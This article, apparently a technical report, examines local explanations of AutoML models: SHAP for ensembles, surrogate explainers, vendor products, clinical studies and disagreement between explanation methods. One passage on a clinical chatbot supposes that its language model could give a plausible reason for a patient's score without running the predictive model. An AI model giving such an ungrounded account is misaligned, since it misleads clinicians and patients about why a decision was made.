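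For ensembles, Erekat and colleagues averaged SHAP values across the base models to get stable rankings. Such an average describes a stacked ensemble only if it uses the combiner's weights. Suppose the combiner weights two models 0.9 and 0.1, and a patient's age adds 0.20 to the first model's output and nothing to the second's. Age then adds 0.18 to the combined output, but the unweighted average would be 0.10.

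The study's final model then averaged the log-odds from all six models, weighting each by its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the positive cases. The SHAP plots cover the five structured-data models separately, but not the final model. They were meant to check whether each model relies on sensible features, and they are enough for that. A doctor who asked why the final model flagged one patient would need all six models' attributions for that patient, in log-odds and combined using the final weights.

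### Combiners that are not weighted sums

No fixed set of weights works if the combiner is nonlinear. Suppose one base model uses only late payments and gives 0.50 to applicants with a late payment and 0.10 to those without. Another uses only the length of credit history and gives 0.90 for a short history and 0.10 for a long one. The combiner is a decision tree that returns 0.80 if both scores are above 0.40, and 0.10 otherwise.

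| Applicant | History's share in its base model | History's true share in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment and short history | +0.80 | +0.35 |
| Short history only | +0.80 | 0 |

The baseline is an applicant with neither problem. Credit history accounts for half of the 0.70 increase in the final score for one applicant and has no effect for the other. Applying a fixed weight to its base-model attribution can't reproduce this difference, because that attribution is the same for both applicants.

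A generalized linear model is easier to handle because it adds up its inputs before applying a link function. If the combiner calculates log-odds as a constant plus weighted base predictions, the weighted attributions are exact for those log-odds but not for the final probability. They are wrong if the combiner takes the base models' probabilities as input while the attributions are in log-odds.

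H2O's method for stacks, Generalized DeepSHAP, can follow a nonlinear combiner more closely. For one background row, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the difference between the two final scores among the base models, treating their predictions as the combiner's features.
2. Divide each base model's share among the original features, in proportion to their attributions in that model.
3. Add up what each feature receives from all the base models.

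H2O repeats this for every background row and averages the results. In the example above, the combiner's output depends equally on both base models for the first applicant, so each gets 0.35, all of which goes to its only feature. For the second applicant, both get zero. When several base models share the same features, the shares generally approximate the Shapley values of the whole stack rather than match them exactly, but they still add up to the right total.

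KernelSHAP and sampling are the most general approach because they need only the ensemble's final scores and so work with any combiner. But each ensemble prediction requires running every base model, so an explanation that needs 200,000 predictions from the lender's ensemble needs 800,000 in total from its four base models.

### Explaining a copy of the model

A surrogate avoids that cost by replacing the ensemble with something easier to explain. Microsoft has used this approach for the AutoML models in its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *解釈可能性* ("Interpretability"), a guide to a preview version of the feature, describes a tool called the mimic explainer. It works as follows:

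1. Run the AutoML tool's data preparation on the training rows to get the engineered features.
2. Record the AutoML model's prediction for each row.
3. Train a surrogate on the engineered features to reproduce those predictions. The surrogate in one of the guide's examples is LightGBM, another kind of boosted-tree model.
4. Calculate attributions for the surrogate's predictions.
5. To explain raw features, combine the attributions of the engineered features that came from the same column.

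The surrogate learns from the AutoML model's predictions rather than the recorded outcomes. If the AutoML model wrongly scores a reliable borrower at 0.60, a good surrogate also scores her at about 0.60.

Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* lists linear models and a single decision tree as other possible surrogates. A simple surrogate is easier to read but will usually copy an ensemble less closely. When a table has few rows and many columns, the user can also have the software generate extra examples to train the surrogate.

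After deployment, the AutoML model produces the score and the explainer built on the surrogate produces the attributions. In Microsoft's sample code, each response contains the AutoML model's prediction and the attributions but not the surrogate's prediction. If the AutoML model gave an applicant 0.60 and the surrogate gave her 0.30, someone reading the response could not see that the two models disagreed.

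Driverless AI offers a surrogate method called K-LIME, which fits linear models to groups of similar rows. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, describe the procedure:

1. Record the Driverless AI model's predictions for the training rows.
2. Sort the rows into K clusters, so that the rows in each cluster have similar values.
3. In each cluster, fit a linear model that predicts the recorded predictions from the original columns.
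4. Choose the K that gives the best overall fit.
5. To explain a case, find its cluster and multiply each coefficient by the case's value for that feature.

A cluster with fewer than 20 rows uses a single linear model fitted to the whole table. K-LIME uses real rows instead of the randomly altered ones in the original LIME, so it does not produce impossible applicants. But everyone in a cluster gets the same coefficients, including people at its edge who have little in common with the typical member.

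H2O calls each product of coefficient and value a reason code. The Driverless AI guide gives an example of a customer with a debt-to-income ratio of 30, a credit score of 600 and $1,000 in savings. The local formula for the risk of default is

0.1 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.0005 × 600 + 0.0002 × 1,000 = 0.9.

The reason codes are 0.3 for the debt ratio, 0.3 for the credit score and 0.2 for the savings. These figures compare the customer with someone who has zero for every feature, and nobody has a credit score of zero. Compared with someone whose score is 700, the customer's credit score contributes 0.0005 × (600 − 700) = −0.05, so it slightly lowers the risk, although the guide lists it as a leading reason for the high risk. Reason codes of this kind are therefore not interchangeable with SHAP values, even if their charts look alike.

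### A good average fit can hide a bad one

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the original model's predictions. A common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ [f(x) − g(x)]² / Σ [f(x) − f̄]²,

where f is the original model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the original model's average prediction. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that gives everyone the average scores 0. Another measure is the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the difference between the two predictions. Driverless AI reports R² for K-LIME and the root mean squared error for a surrogate decision tree.

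A surrogate can do well on these measures and still miss the reason for a single decision, as Ana's case shows. The lender refused her because of a recent bankruptcy, and she did not have high debt. Suppose the lender explained its model with a surrogate that used only debt, scoring people with high debt at 0.405 and everyone else at 0.105. The surrogate would have an R² of 0.90 and a root mean squared error of 0.05, and it would agree with the real model on 99.5% of decisions.

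For Ana, the surrogate would be useless. The real model scored her at 0.60, and the surrogate would score her at 0.105. Its explanation would show her lack of high debt lowering her risk by 0.15 and would leave out her bankruptcy. The surrogate fits well on average because the applicants it gets wrong are those with a recent bankruptcy, who make up only 1% of the total.

In a Titanic passenger example, Hall and colleagues report that the global linear surrogate explained about 75% of the variation in the model's predictions, and they call the explanations reasonable approximations. That level of fit may be enough to see that sex and cabin class mattered overall, but it does not show whether the surrogate was right about any one passenger.

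The simplest individual check is to compare the two predictions for that person. Hall and colleagues do this for a credit card customer whom Driverless AI scored at 0.740 and K-LIME at 0.817. They consider these scores close enough that the displayed reason codes are probably accurate. The largest reason code was 0.251, for a payment two months late. The next four were 0.056, 0.041, 0.037 and 0.019, all smaller than the 0.077 difference between the two predictions. The comparison supports naming the recent late payment as the main reason, but it gives little support for the order of the others.

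A surrogate can also match the original model's prediction but explain it incorrectly. If it overstates one feature's contribution and understates another's by the same amount, the errors cancel and the score stays the same.

When K-LIME fits badly, H2O suggests that leave-one-covariate-out values may explain the case better. But in the version Hall and colleagues describe, Driverless AI calculates these values from a random forest surrogate, so a user who switches to them should check that surrogate's prediction as well.

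### From engineered features back to the applicant's facts

Even an exact explanation of the deployed model may attribute parts of a prediction to engineered features, such as the weekday of an account date. Microsoft recommends raw explanations for users who want to interpret a model using the columns of their original table. It also says that engineered explanations can show which category of a feature made a difference.

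To get from one to the other, software needs rules for carrying shares backwards through each step of the data preparation. CaTabRa publishes the rules it uses:

| Preparation step | What happens to the shares |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a column | The share stays the same |
| Splitting one column into several, such as one per category | The column gets the sum of the shares |
| Dropping a column | The column gets zero |
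| Mixing columns in a weighted sum | Each column gets a portion based on the size of its coefficient |
| Certain more complex transformations | CaTabRa cannot carry the shares back |

Adding up the shares of the columns made from one original column keeps the total right, but the original column's share can depend on how the software split it. Suppose a tool turns an account's opening date into a year and a month, and a model adds 0.30 to an applicant's score only if she has a late payment and an account less than six months old. The applicant whose score is being explained has a late payment and opened her account in October 2026. The baseline applicant has no late payment and opened an account in February 2015.

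The extra 0.30 appears only when the year, the month and the late payment all have her values, so each gets 0.10. The software then reports 0.20 for the account date and 0.10 for the late payment. The date gets more credit only because the software split it into two columns. If the software had treated the date as one feature from the start, the date and the late payment would each have received 0.15.

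An engineered feature that mixes several columns is harder to explain. Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce the number of columns, replaces them with weighted sums called components. Suppose a component is 0.8 × income + 0.6 × debt, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with average income and debt two standard deviations above average has a component value of 1.2. If this component's share of the prediction is +0.12, all of it is due to the applicant's debt.

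CaTabRa's rule uses the coefficients but not the applicant's values, so income would get 0.8/1.4 of the share, about +0.07, and debt would get about +0.05. Her income would appear as the main reason even though it is exactly average. According to CaTabRa, its backward steps can also break additivity, especially for transformations like this one, so the shares may no longer add up to the difference from the average prediction.

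By default, Driverless AI explains original features with what H2O calls the naive Shapley method, which splits each engineered feature's contribution equally among the columns used to build it. Suppose a model uses the ratio of debt to income. An applicant has a debt of $10,000 and an income of $20,000, and the baseline applicant has the same debt but an income of $50,000. If the higher ratio adds 0.12 to the applicant's score, the method assigns 0.06 to her debt and 0.06 to her income, although her debt is the same as the baseline applicant's.

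The even split can matter for fairness. The Driverless AI guide mentions an engineered feature that groups customers by bill amount, education, marital status and sex, and replaces these values with an estimate of the outcome for each group. If this feature contributes +0.20 to a prediction, the even split assigns +0.05 to sex, whether or not the estimate differs between otherwise similar men and women. An auditor could find discrimination that does not exist, or miss part of a larger effect.

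Microsoft's package avoids such guesses by supporting raw explanations only for transformations that start from a single column. It can add up the shares for separate employment categories, but it has no rule for a debt-to-income ratio.

### Explaining the whole pipeline

An explanation can instead treat the data preparation and the model as one function. The software changes the applicant's original values, reruns every preparation step and records the final score. In the debt-to-income example, replacing her debt with the baseline's leaves the score unchanged, so debt gets zero and income gets the full 0.12. This method also keeps engineered features consistent with one another. For example, an account's year and month always come from the same date.

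CaTabRa explains the whole pipeline with KernelSHAP only when it cannot map the feature contributions back to the original features, and it warns that this might be very slow. Driverless AI offers a similar calculation as an option. Explaining the whole pipeline takes more computation because each prediction includes preparing the data, and the software cannot use TreeSHAP's shortcut, which works only on the model itself.

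However, a table usually has fewer raw features than engineered ones, so an exact explanation of the raw features needs fewer runs. The lender's table has seven raw features once the software has dropped the currency column, and these form 128 coalitions. With 100 background applicants, an exact explanation takes 12,800 runs of the pipeline. That is practical for one refused applicant, but a lender with millions of customers may not want to do it for all of them. With 18 raw features, the same calculation would take about 26 million runs, and the lender would have to sample.

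### Checks that a user can run

A lender can find many of these faults without knowing how the explanation software works:

- **Compare the models.** The name and version of the explained model should match those of the deployed model. Microsoft's guide registers the AutoML model and its explainer separately, so a lender could replace one and forget the other. A change of software is another reason to check. According to *Changes coming to H2O-3 open source*, H2O is moving the component that runs exported models, the MOJO runtime, out of its open-source version from release 3.46.0.12. A lender that switches to another way of running its model should score the same applicants before and after.
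- **Compare the scales.** The lender should establish whether the shares are in probabilities or log-odds, and convert only their total.
- **Add up the shares.** The baseline plus the shares should equal the deployed score, after any conversion. The CatBoost explanation fails this test because it adds up to 0.21 and the lender used 0.28. Driverless AI approximates Shapley values by default to save time, so its users should turn that setting off before they test the total.
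- **Show the surrogate's prediction.** If the explanation comes from a surrogate, its prediction for the applicant should appear next to the deployed score. A large gap is a reason to withhold the explanation.

Feature contributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the features. The even split of the debt-to-income ratio and CaTabRa's split in the example with income and debt both add up correctly. To test the division, the lender can explain the whole pipeline from the raw data of a few dozen refused applicants and check whether the main reasons match those from its usual method.

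## What current AutoML products provide for a single prediction

A lender can run more of these checks with some products than with others. Some products can return attributions with each score, while others offer only a global ranking of features.

DataRobot and Dataiku sell platforms that let business users build models without writing code. DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations overview* compares the platform's two local methods, and Dataiku's *Methods for Explaining Individual Predictions* gives the formulas Dataiku uses. AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* outlines the explanations in Autopilot, Amazon's AutoML service. Databricks' *What is AutoML?* describes a tool that writes out the code for the models it trains. Oracle's *MySQL HeatWave User Guide* covers a service that trains and runs models inside a database. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, also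 does this, and Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* lists its explanation functions. The table also covers AutoGluon and Prior Labs' TabPFN.

The first column gives a date or version where the vendor states one. The undated entries follow the documentation available in December 2026.

| Product | Global method | Local method | Models covered locally | Local on by default? | With live predictions? | Main limits |
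|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot (April 2026) | Permutation or averaged SHAP | SHAP, or XEMP where SHAP is unsupported | All types, by one method or the other | No | Yes, on request | Data up to 1 GB; XEMP uses at most 50 features |
| AWS Autopilot (undated) | SHAP after training | SHAP through Clarify | Any, since the method is model-agnostic | Not stated | Yes | None stated |
| Databricks AutoML (before Runtime 18.0 ML) | SHAP in a notebook | The same SHAP code | Classification and regression | No | Not described | Heavy memory use; no longer built in |
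| AutoGluon (undated) | Permutation | None in its importance function | – | – | – | Can take longer than training |
| Oracle HeatWave (undated) | Separate model explainer | Permutation-based, or SHAP | Not specified | Ready after training, but on request | On request, for a row or a table | 100 features; SHAP needs an extra step |
| Dataiku (version 13) | The model's own importance, or a surrogate's | Shapley values or ICE | Models trained with its Python software, except Keras | No | Optional when scoring | Slow; considers only the top features globally |
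| Prior Labs TabPFN (undated) | Plots of SHAP values, permutation | Shapley values | TabPFN | No, separate installation | Through code | Needs a graphics processor or paid cloud use |
| Google Cloud AutoML for tables (undated) | A percentage for each feature | Sampled Shapley values | Classification and regression | No | Yes, on request | Unclear after March 2027 |
| Google Cloud BigQuery, AutoML models (undated) | Mean absolute attribution | None | – | – | – | Global only |
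| Google Cloud BigQuery, other models (undated) | Mean absolute attribution | TreeSHAP and other methods | Linear models, trees, neural networks | No | Yes, through a separate function | Method depends on the model |

None of these vendors says that every prediction automatically comes with a local explanation. The user usually has to request one, and may first have to install software or write code.

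### DataRobot's two methods

DataRobot's current interface chooses the method for explaining a single prediction based on what the model predicts. Models that choose among three or more classes, detect anomalies or sort cases into clusters get XEMP ("eXemplar-based Explanations of Model Predictions"), DataRobot's proprietary method, and all others get SHAP, according to DataRobot's *Individual Prediction Explanations (XEMP)*. If a hospital replaced a yes-or-no prediction of urgency with three levels, it would switch from SHAP to XEMP, and the figures its doctors saw would change meaning.

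XEMP changes one feature at a time, whereas SHAP averages over changes to several features. XEMP's exact formula is not public, but when features interact, figures calculated one feature at a time may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as Ben's case showed. A caseworker should therefore not add up XEMP figures. DataRobot recommends SHAP for explaining how a prediction got from the average to its final value, and XEMP for finding the individual feature that changed it most.

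DataRobot says SHAP runs 5 to 20 times as fast as XEMP and is easier for regulators to audit because its code is open. DataRobot once supported only SHAP in its newer interface because of this transparency, but it now uses XEMP there for models that SHAP does not cover.

The documentation is less clear about blenders, DataRobot's name for ensembles. The overview lists SHAP as supported for all models in the newer interface, but a later list on the same page excludes blenders without specifying an interface, so the exclusion may apply only to the older one. A lender should request an explanation for a test applicant before deploying a blender.

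Even with SHAP, the lender has to request an explanation for the specific applicant. When a user presses "Compute" on a model's page, DataRobot by default explains five cases spread across the range of predictions. These give a builder a quick impression of the model but will probably not include a particular refused applicant. The lender can load that applicant's data separately or request the explanation along with the prediction.

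### When the global ranking limits the local explanation

Some products use global importance to decide which features a local explanation may contain. XEMP considers at most the 50 features with the highest global importance, so it would exclude at least 411 of the 461 features in the child-welfare model. It also leaves out features with extremely low importance, to avoid suggesting an effect where there was little or none.

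Dataiku's limit can be much tighter. If the user asks for N reasons, the software calculates attributions only for the 5 × N features with the highest global importance, and returns the N largest. If the model has no importance scores of its own, Dataiku trains a random forest as a surrogate and uses the forest's ranking.

This rule could hide the reason for Ana's refusal. Suppose her lender's model had 40 features, and a recent bankruptcy ranked 16th because it affected only 1% of applicants. If the loan officer asked for the three main reasons, Dataiku would consider only the top 15 features, so the bankruptcy could not appear even if it had added more to her score than all the other features combined. The officer would see three other reasons, with no sign that anything was missing.

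Dataiku's *Individual prediction explanations* warns that the software can miss a feature that matters for only a small fraction of cases. An older version had a looser limit of the top 10 × N features, so the same request would have covered 30 features and could have included the bankruptcy.

The lender can avoid the problem by asking for more reasons than it intends to show. With 40 features, a request for eight reasons covers all of them. The calculation takes longer, but the officer can then report the three largest attributions.

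HeatWave also limits its explanations, covering only the 100 "most relevant" features. Oracle's guide does not specify whether this means relevant to the whole model or to the row in question. This ambiguity does not affect tables with fewer than 100 features.

### Why local explanations are often off by default

Local explanations take computing time and memory. Databricks' AutoML doesn't calculate SHAP values by default because the calculation needs a lot of memory. For classification and regression, it generates notebooks, documents that combine code and results, so an analyst can read and change the code behind a model. The notebooks include code for SHAP values, but to run it, the analyst has to find the section on feature importance, change one setting to "True" and run the notebook again. That is easy for someone who programs, but a business user who only looks at the results may never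 learn that the option exists.

In versions up to Runtime 11.1 ML, the notebooks produced no SHAP plots if the table contained even one column with dates and times.

Databricks has since removed AutoML from Runtime ML, the package of machine-learning software that runs on its platform, according to the release notes for version 18.0. Support for that version has ended, but later versions do not include AutoML as a built-in library either. Version 18.0 still came with the SHAP, XGBoost and LightGBM libraries, so an analyst could train and explain a model but had to write the code that AutoML used to generate.

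Dataiku estimates that explaining the five most influential features takes 10 to 1,000 times as long as scoring alone, so a batch that takes one minute to score could take from ten minutes to almost 17 hours with explanations. Users can choose Shapley values or a faster method based on individual conditional expectation, which takes about 20 to 50 times as long as scoring.

The faster method replaces one feature's value with values from other rows, averages the predictions and subtracts the result from the applicant's score. For Ben, who scored 0.80 because he had both a late payment and a short history, the two methods would give the following shares if all four combinations were equally common and the average score were therefore 0.35:

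| Dataiku method | Late payment | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ICE | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the real difference of 0.45. For a model with two outcomes, Dataiku calculates in log-odds, so its figures would differ, but the ICE shares would still not add up. Dataiku suggests comparing both methods on test data and using ICE if the results are close enough. Dataiku's *Concept* guide describes ICE as faster and Shapley values as potentially more accurate.

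HeatWave also makes the faster option the default. Once a model is ready, the user can call one function to explain a row or another to explain a whole table. The default explainer is called permutation importance, but it must work differently from the usual global measure of that name, because it does not need the real outcome and so cannot measure a loss of accuracy. Users who want SHAP have to run a separate command first.

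TabPFN needs an extension to compute Shapley values, and a graphics processor to run locally. Prior Labs gives the example of a heart-disease model with an average prediction of 53%. One chart shows how each feature moved the prediction from that average to 100% for the highest-risk patient, and another shows how the features moved it to 1% for the lowest-risk patient. The extension can also measure the joint effect of pairs of features. For Ben, this could show separately the 0.40 that arose only because he had both problems.

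Users without a graphics processor can send their rows to Prior Labs' cloud service, which charges for every predicted row, including the artificial rows used to compute an explanation. The usual SHAP tool makes about two requests for each person whose prediction it explains, so 1,000 people require about 2,000 requests, which can take over 20 minutes. Prior Labs supplies its own function that combines many explanations in each request.

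Google Cloud warns that a large attribution from its tools shows only that the model uses a feature, not that the feature is really related to the outcome. Prior Labs goes too far in arguing that TabPFN's attributions reflect genuine patterns because the model does not overfit to individual training rows. A model that generalises well can still rely on a proxy.

AutoGluon's importance function has no option for explaining a single prediction. Passing it one applicant's row would not help, because the function works by shuffling each column's values, and shuffling a single value changes nothing. The global calculation can take longer than training, since its running time is roughly the number of features multiplied by the time needed to predict all the rows.

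The function has an option to shuffle the features that a particular model received, including the predictions of base models, instead of the original columns. Someone building a stacked ensemble could use this to see how much the stack relies on each base model overall. But to explain one applicant's score, they would have to connect AutoGluon to a separate tool such as KernelSHAP.

### What Google's shutdown affects

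On 16 March 2026, Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, the explanation service on its machine-learning platform. Google will add no new features and plans to shut the service down on 16 March 2027. It suggests the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives.

The product names in Google's documentation make the effects harder to trace. According to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*, a new product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, has taken over Vertex AI's features. Some of Google's pages now use the new name, but the shutdown notice uses the old one.

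**AutoML models for tables.** Google has not announced an end date for its current AutoML for tabular data. Its list of discontinued products includes the predecessor, AutoML Tables, which closed in July 2024, but not the current product. The page on attributions for classification and regression still has instructions for requesting them for one case or a batch, and it has no shutdown notice. But Google does not say there whether these attributions depend on the service that is closing. Until Google clarifies this, a lender should plan for the possibility that after March 2027 its models will still produce scores but not local explanations.

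BigQuery's own explanation functions have no shutdown notice either. ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT returns a prediction with its attributions for linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks that the user trains in BigQuery. For an AutoML model, the only option is ML.GLOBAL_EXPLAIN, which averages the absolute attributions over the evaluation data.

Google's software calculates that average from an attribution for every evaluation row, so it can explain single predictions of an AutoML model, but BigQuery offers no function that does this for a new applicant. A lender that uses AutoML gets only an overall ranking of features, although it could get exact SHAP values for each applicant if it chose boosted trees itself.

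**BigQuery models on an endpoint.** Users can also deploy boosted trees, random forests and certain neural networks from BigQuery to Agent Platform and turn on explanations there. The shutdown threatens this BigQuery option most because the explanations come from the platform instead of BigQuery's own functions. A lender with a tree model could go back to BigQuery's ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT.

To replace the service with the SHAP library, an analyst has to write code that sends altered rows to the deployed model, and choose a baseline and the number of coalitions. An explanation that needs 200,000 predictions may be fast and inexpensive on a local computer but slow or expensive through a cloud service. Neither SHAP nor LIME replaces the Vertex service's search for similar past cases.

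The new explanations may also differ from the old ones, for example because the baseline has changed. A lender can check for differences by using both tools to explain the predictions for the same few dozen applicants while the old tool still works.

### Do no-code tools stop at global importance?

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues write in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) that no-code platforms often offer only simple global feature importance or static plots. They name Google Cloud AutoML, H2O Driverless AI, Orange3, KNIME and RapidMiner as examples.

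The claim is too broad for Google's AutoML and Driverless AI. Google offers local attributions for its AutoML models, and Driverless AI was already producing reason codes for single customers in 2017. DataRobot and Dataiku have interactive displays for individual cases, and Azure's AutoML could return attributions from a surrogate model. The claim does fit AutoML models in BigQuery and AutoGluon's importance function, although AutoGluon requires some code. It may also be right about Orange3, KNIME and RapidMiner.

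*AutoML accurately predicts endovascular mechanical thrombectomy in acute large vessel ischemic stroke* makes nearly the opposite claim, that most AutoML tools have built SHAP into their code. The two claims are easier to reconcile if one separates what the software can do from what its users see. For example, Databricks' notebooks contained SHAP code, but users who kept the default settings got no SHAP values.

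Abarca and colleagues have better support for their claim that most explanation methods require programming. To address this, they developed a module for DashAI, an open-source no-code tool, that offers KernelSHAP alongside two global methods in the same interface. They tested the module with 20 people.

### What clinical researchers do with these tools

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* recommends AutoGluon to clinical researchers who may lack machine learning expertise, because it is accurate and needs little manual work. These researchers are also the least likely to be able to add local explanations themselves.

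Rankovic, Rankovic and Lukic (2025), in *Innovations in early detection of chronic non-communicable diseases among adolescents*, used data from a Serbian health centre to predict high blood pressure and excess insulin. They gave three AutoML tools 12 minutes each, and AutoGluon's weighted ensembles did best on the original data. They then used permutation importance and SHAP to rank the features by their contribution to the best model.

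That is a global question, although SHAP can also answer local ones. The paper's review of earlier work describes a diabetes model in which body mass index mattered more than age for younger people but less for older people. A single global ranking of the two features would therefore be wrong for one of these groups.

Papers sometimes call a model explainable because they rank its features by importance. The interpretability section of *TabPFN-based explainable machine learning for predicting neonatal hyperbilirubinemia*, a study of severe jaundice in newborns, reports permutation importance. Shuffling the number of maternal diseases across patients lowered the model's AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.9991 to 0.8725. This shows that the model depends heavily on the mother's health, but a doctor whose patient has a healthy mother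 would need to know what else raised that baby's risk.

Researchers may report feature rankings even when their product offers more. *Expert-augmented automated machine learning optimizes hemodynamic predictors of spinal cord injury outcome* used DataRobot and lists permutation importance and partial dependence among its results from the platform. That may be the right choice for a study of which blood-pressure readings matter during surgery.

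Alahdab, El Shawi and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-level explainable machine learning to predict major adverse cardiovascular events*, added a local method, LIME, to explain the predictions for two patients. They studied 956 patients in Houston who had two kinds of heart scan, and predicted who would die, have a heart attack or need a later procedure to restore blood flow. They selected ten of 137 variables, and the open-source tool auto-sklearn combined its best models into an ensemble.

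The paper ranks the features by permutation importance and then uses LIME to explain the predictions for two randomly selected patients. The most important feature globally was a score that counts the segments of the heart's arteries with plaque (fatty deposits in the artery wall). The paper does not list this score among the main factors for either patient, although for the low-risk patient it lists only factors that raised the risk. Having ever smoked ranked ninth globally but was among the main factors for both patients. A doctor who discussed only the top of the global list with them could have left out smoking.

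The model predicted both patients' outcomes correctly, but it missed 31 of the 102 patients who went on to have an event. An explanation for one of those 31 would have been more informative, because it might have shown whether the model lacked a relevant fact or gave too much weight to a reassuring one.

**Google's AutoML with the What-If Tool.** Abbas, O'Byrne and colleagues (2022) went furthest in examining single cases, in *Evaluating an automated machine learning model that predicts visual acuity outcomes*. They used AutoML Tables to predict whether patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London would meet the UK driving standard for vision after a year of injections for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The data covered 1,631 eyes. Google's software built an ensemble of 10 neural networks and 15 sets of boosted trees, which did about as well as a model the team designed by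 hand.

Vision at the start of treatment accounted for about 50% of the global importance, age for 11% and ethnicity for 10%. The paper then looks at two patients whose predictions turned on something else:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | White woman, 76 | Asian man, 81 |
| Prediction | Above the standard, correct | Below the standard, wrong |
| Deciding feature | Fluid under the retina | Ethnicity |
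| Effect of changing it | Prediction flips at about 0.4 mm³ of fluid | Prediction flips if his ethnicity is "British" |

Patient A's score was 0.524, compared with a baseline of 0.48. The fluid under her retina added 0.044, which equals the whole difference, so the effects of her other features roughly cancelled out. This feature accounted for less than 8% of the global importance. Like Ana's lender, a doctor who relied on the global ranking would have given her the wrong main reason.

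Through Patient B's case, the team found that the model generally underestimated Asian patients' chances of a good outcome. Lowering the cutoff for a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced the share of false negatives in this group from 22.6% to 9.7%, but raised false positives from 6.5% to 12.9%. A slightly better initial eyesight score would also have reversed Patient B's prediction, and such measurements involve some human error.

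AutoML Tables compared each patient with an artificial patient who had the average value for every numeric feature and the most common value for every categorical feature. Anyone of the most common ethnicity would therefore have received an attribution of zero for ethnicity, even if their ethnicity had helped them compared with other patients.

AutoML Tables supplied the attributions. Abbas and colleagues used the What-If Tool, a free program that is separate from AutoML Tables, for the plots and the hypothetical changes. Setting it up took some Python and command-line work, and they made a video to help doctors repeat it. Google closed AutoML Tables in 2024, so a team that wanted to repeat the study would have to move to Google's current product and check that it can still get local attributions there.

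### Building a model by conversation

*CliMB* (2024) presents a no-code chatbot, based on a language model, that helps clinicians build a predictive model from their own data in a single conversation. The clinician describes the problem in ordinary language, and the system produces a model, charts and a summary of the method. The researchers compared it with a version of GPT-4, watched clinicians use it on their own datasets and surveyed others about it.

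A clinician can learn from a summary of the method how the software built the model, which partly replaces the knowledge an analyst would have had. The summary does not explain why one patient got a high score. If the clinician asks an assistant of this kind for the reason, its language model could write a plausible answer from general medical knowledge without running the predictive model. Before using such an answer, the clinician should ask for the attributions behind it and check them as they would check attributions from any other tool.

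## Why explanations of the same prediction disagree

A doctor who explains one patient's risk score with two tools may get two different lists of reasons, even if both tools use the same baseline and explain the deployed model. The list can also change if she runs the same tool again, if one of the patient's measurements changes slightly, or if the hospital switches to an equally accurate model. Each kind of disagreement has its own measure and needs a different response.

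### Different methods

Suppose two methods give these as the four largest attributions for one refused loan applicant:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (+) | Late payments (+) |
| 2 | Short history (+) | Employment (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 4 | Debt (+) | Short history (+) |

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. The last two use a set of features that the user chooses, here late payments, history and income. The results for the two lists above are as follows.

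| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are in both lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same rank | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 1/4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |
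| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of the chosen features | 0.5 |

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost none of them minded if the numbers differed, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. But they expected the methods to give the same top features in the same order.

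Two explanations of the same prediction can disagree and both be right, because they can measure different things. Suppose a model's risk score falls by 0.05 for every extra $10,000 of income, and an applicant's income is exactly average. A method that reports slopes may rank income first, because it measures how much her score would change if her income changed. SHAP gives income zero, because it measures how much her income moved her score from the baseline, and an average income doesn't move it at all.

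Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on real data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several people, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger in the loan data, perhaps because more features allow more possible rankings. Sampling error explains little of this, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. Four of the six methods need gradients and do not work on decision trees, so only the comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP applies to the tree ensembles that AutoML often builds.

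In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. Of the reasons they gave, 33% were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

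None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the model better. Intuition can be especially misleading when a model has a fault. For example, if a model treats branch numbers as quantities, a builder who trusts intuition will reject the explanation that reveals the fault.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

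*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. This would spare a loan officer from choosing between two lists. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about what would change a decision, so their explanations still need to be checked.

### Random sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, so a second run can rank the features differently even though the model and the person stay the same. Ben, the applicant who scored 0.80, has Shapley values of 0.40 for his short history and 0.30 for his late payment. With only two features, the software can calculate these exactly, but if it averaged 25 randomly sampled orders instead, about 11% of runs would wrongly rank the late payment first. With 100 orders, fewer than 1% would.

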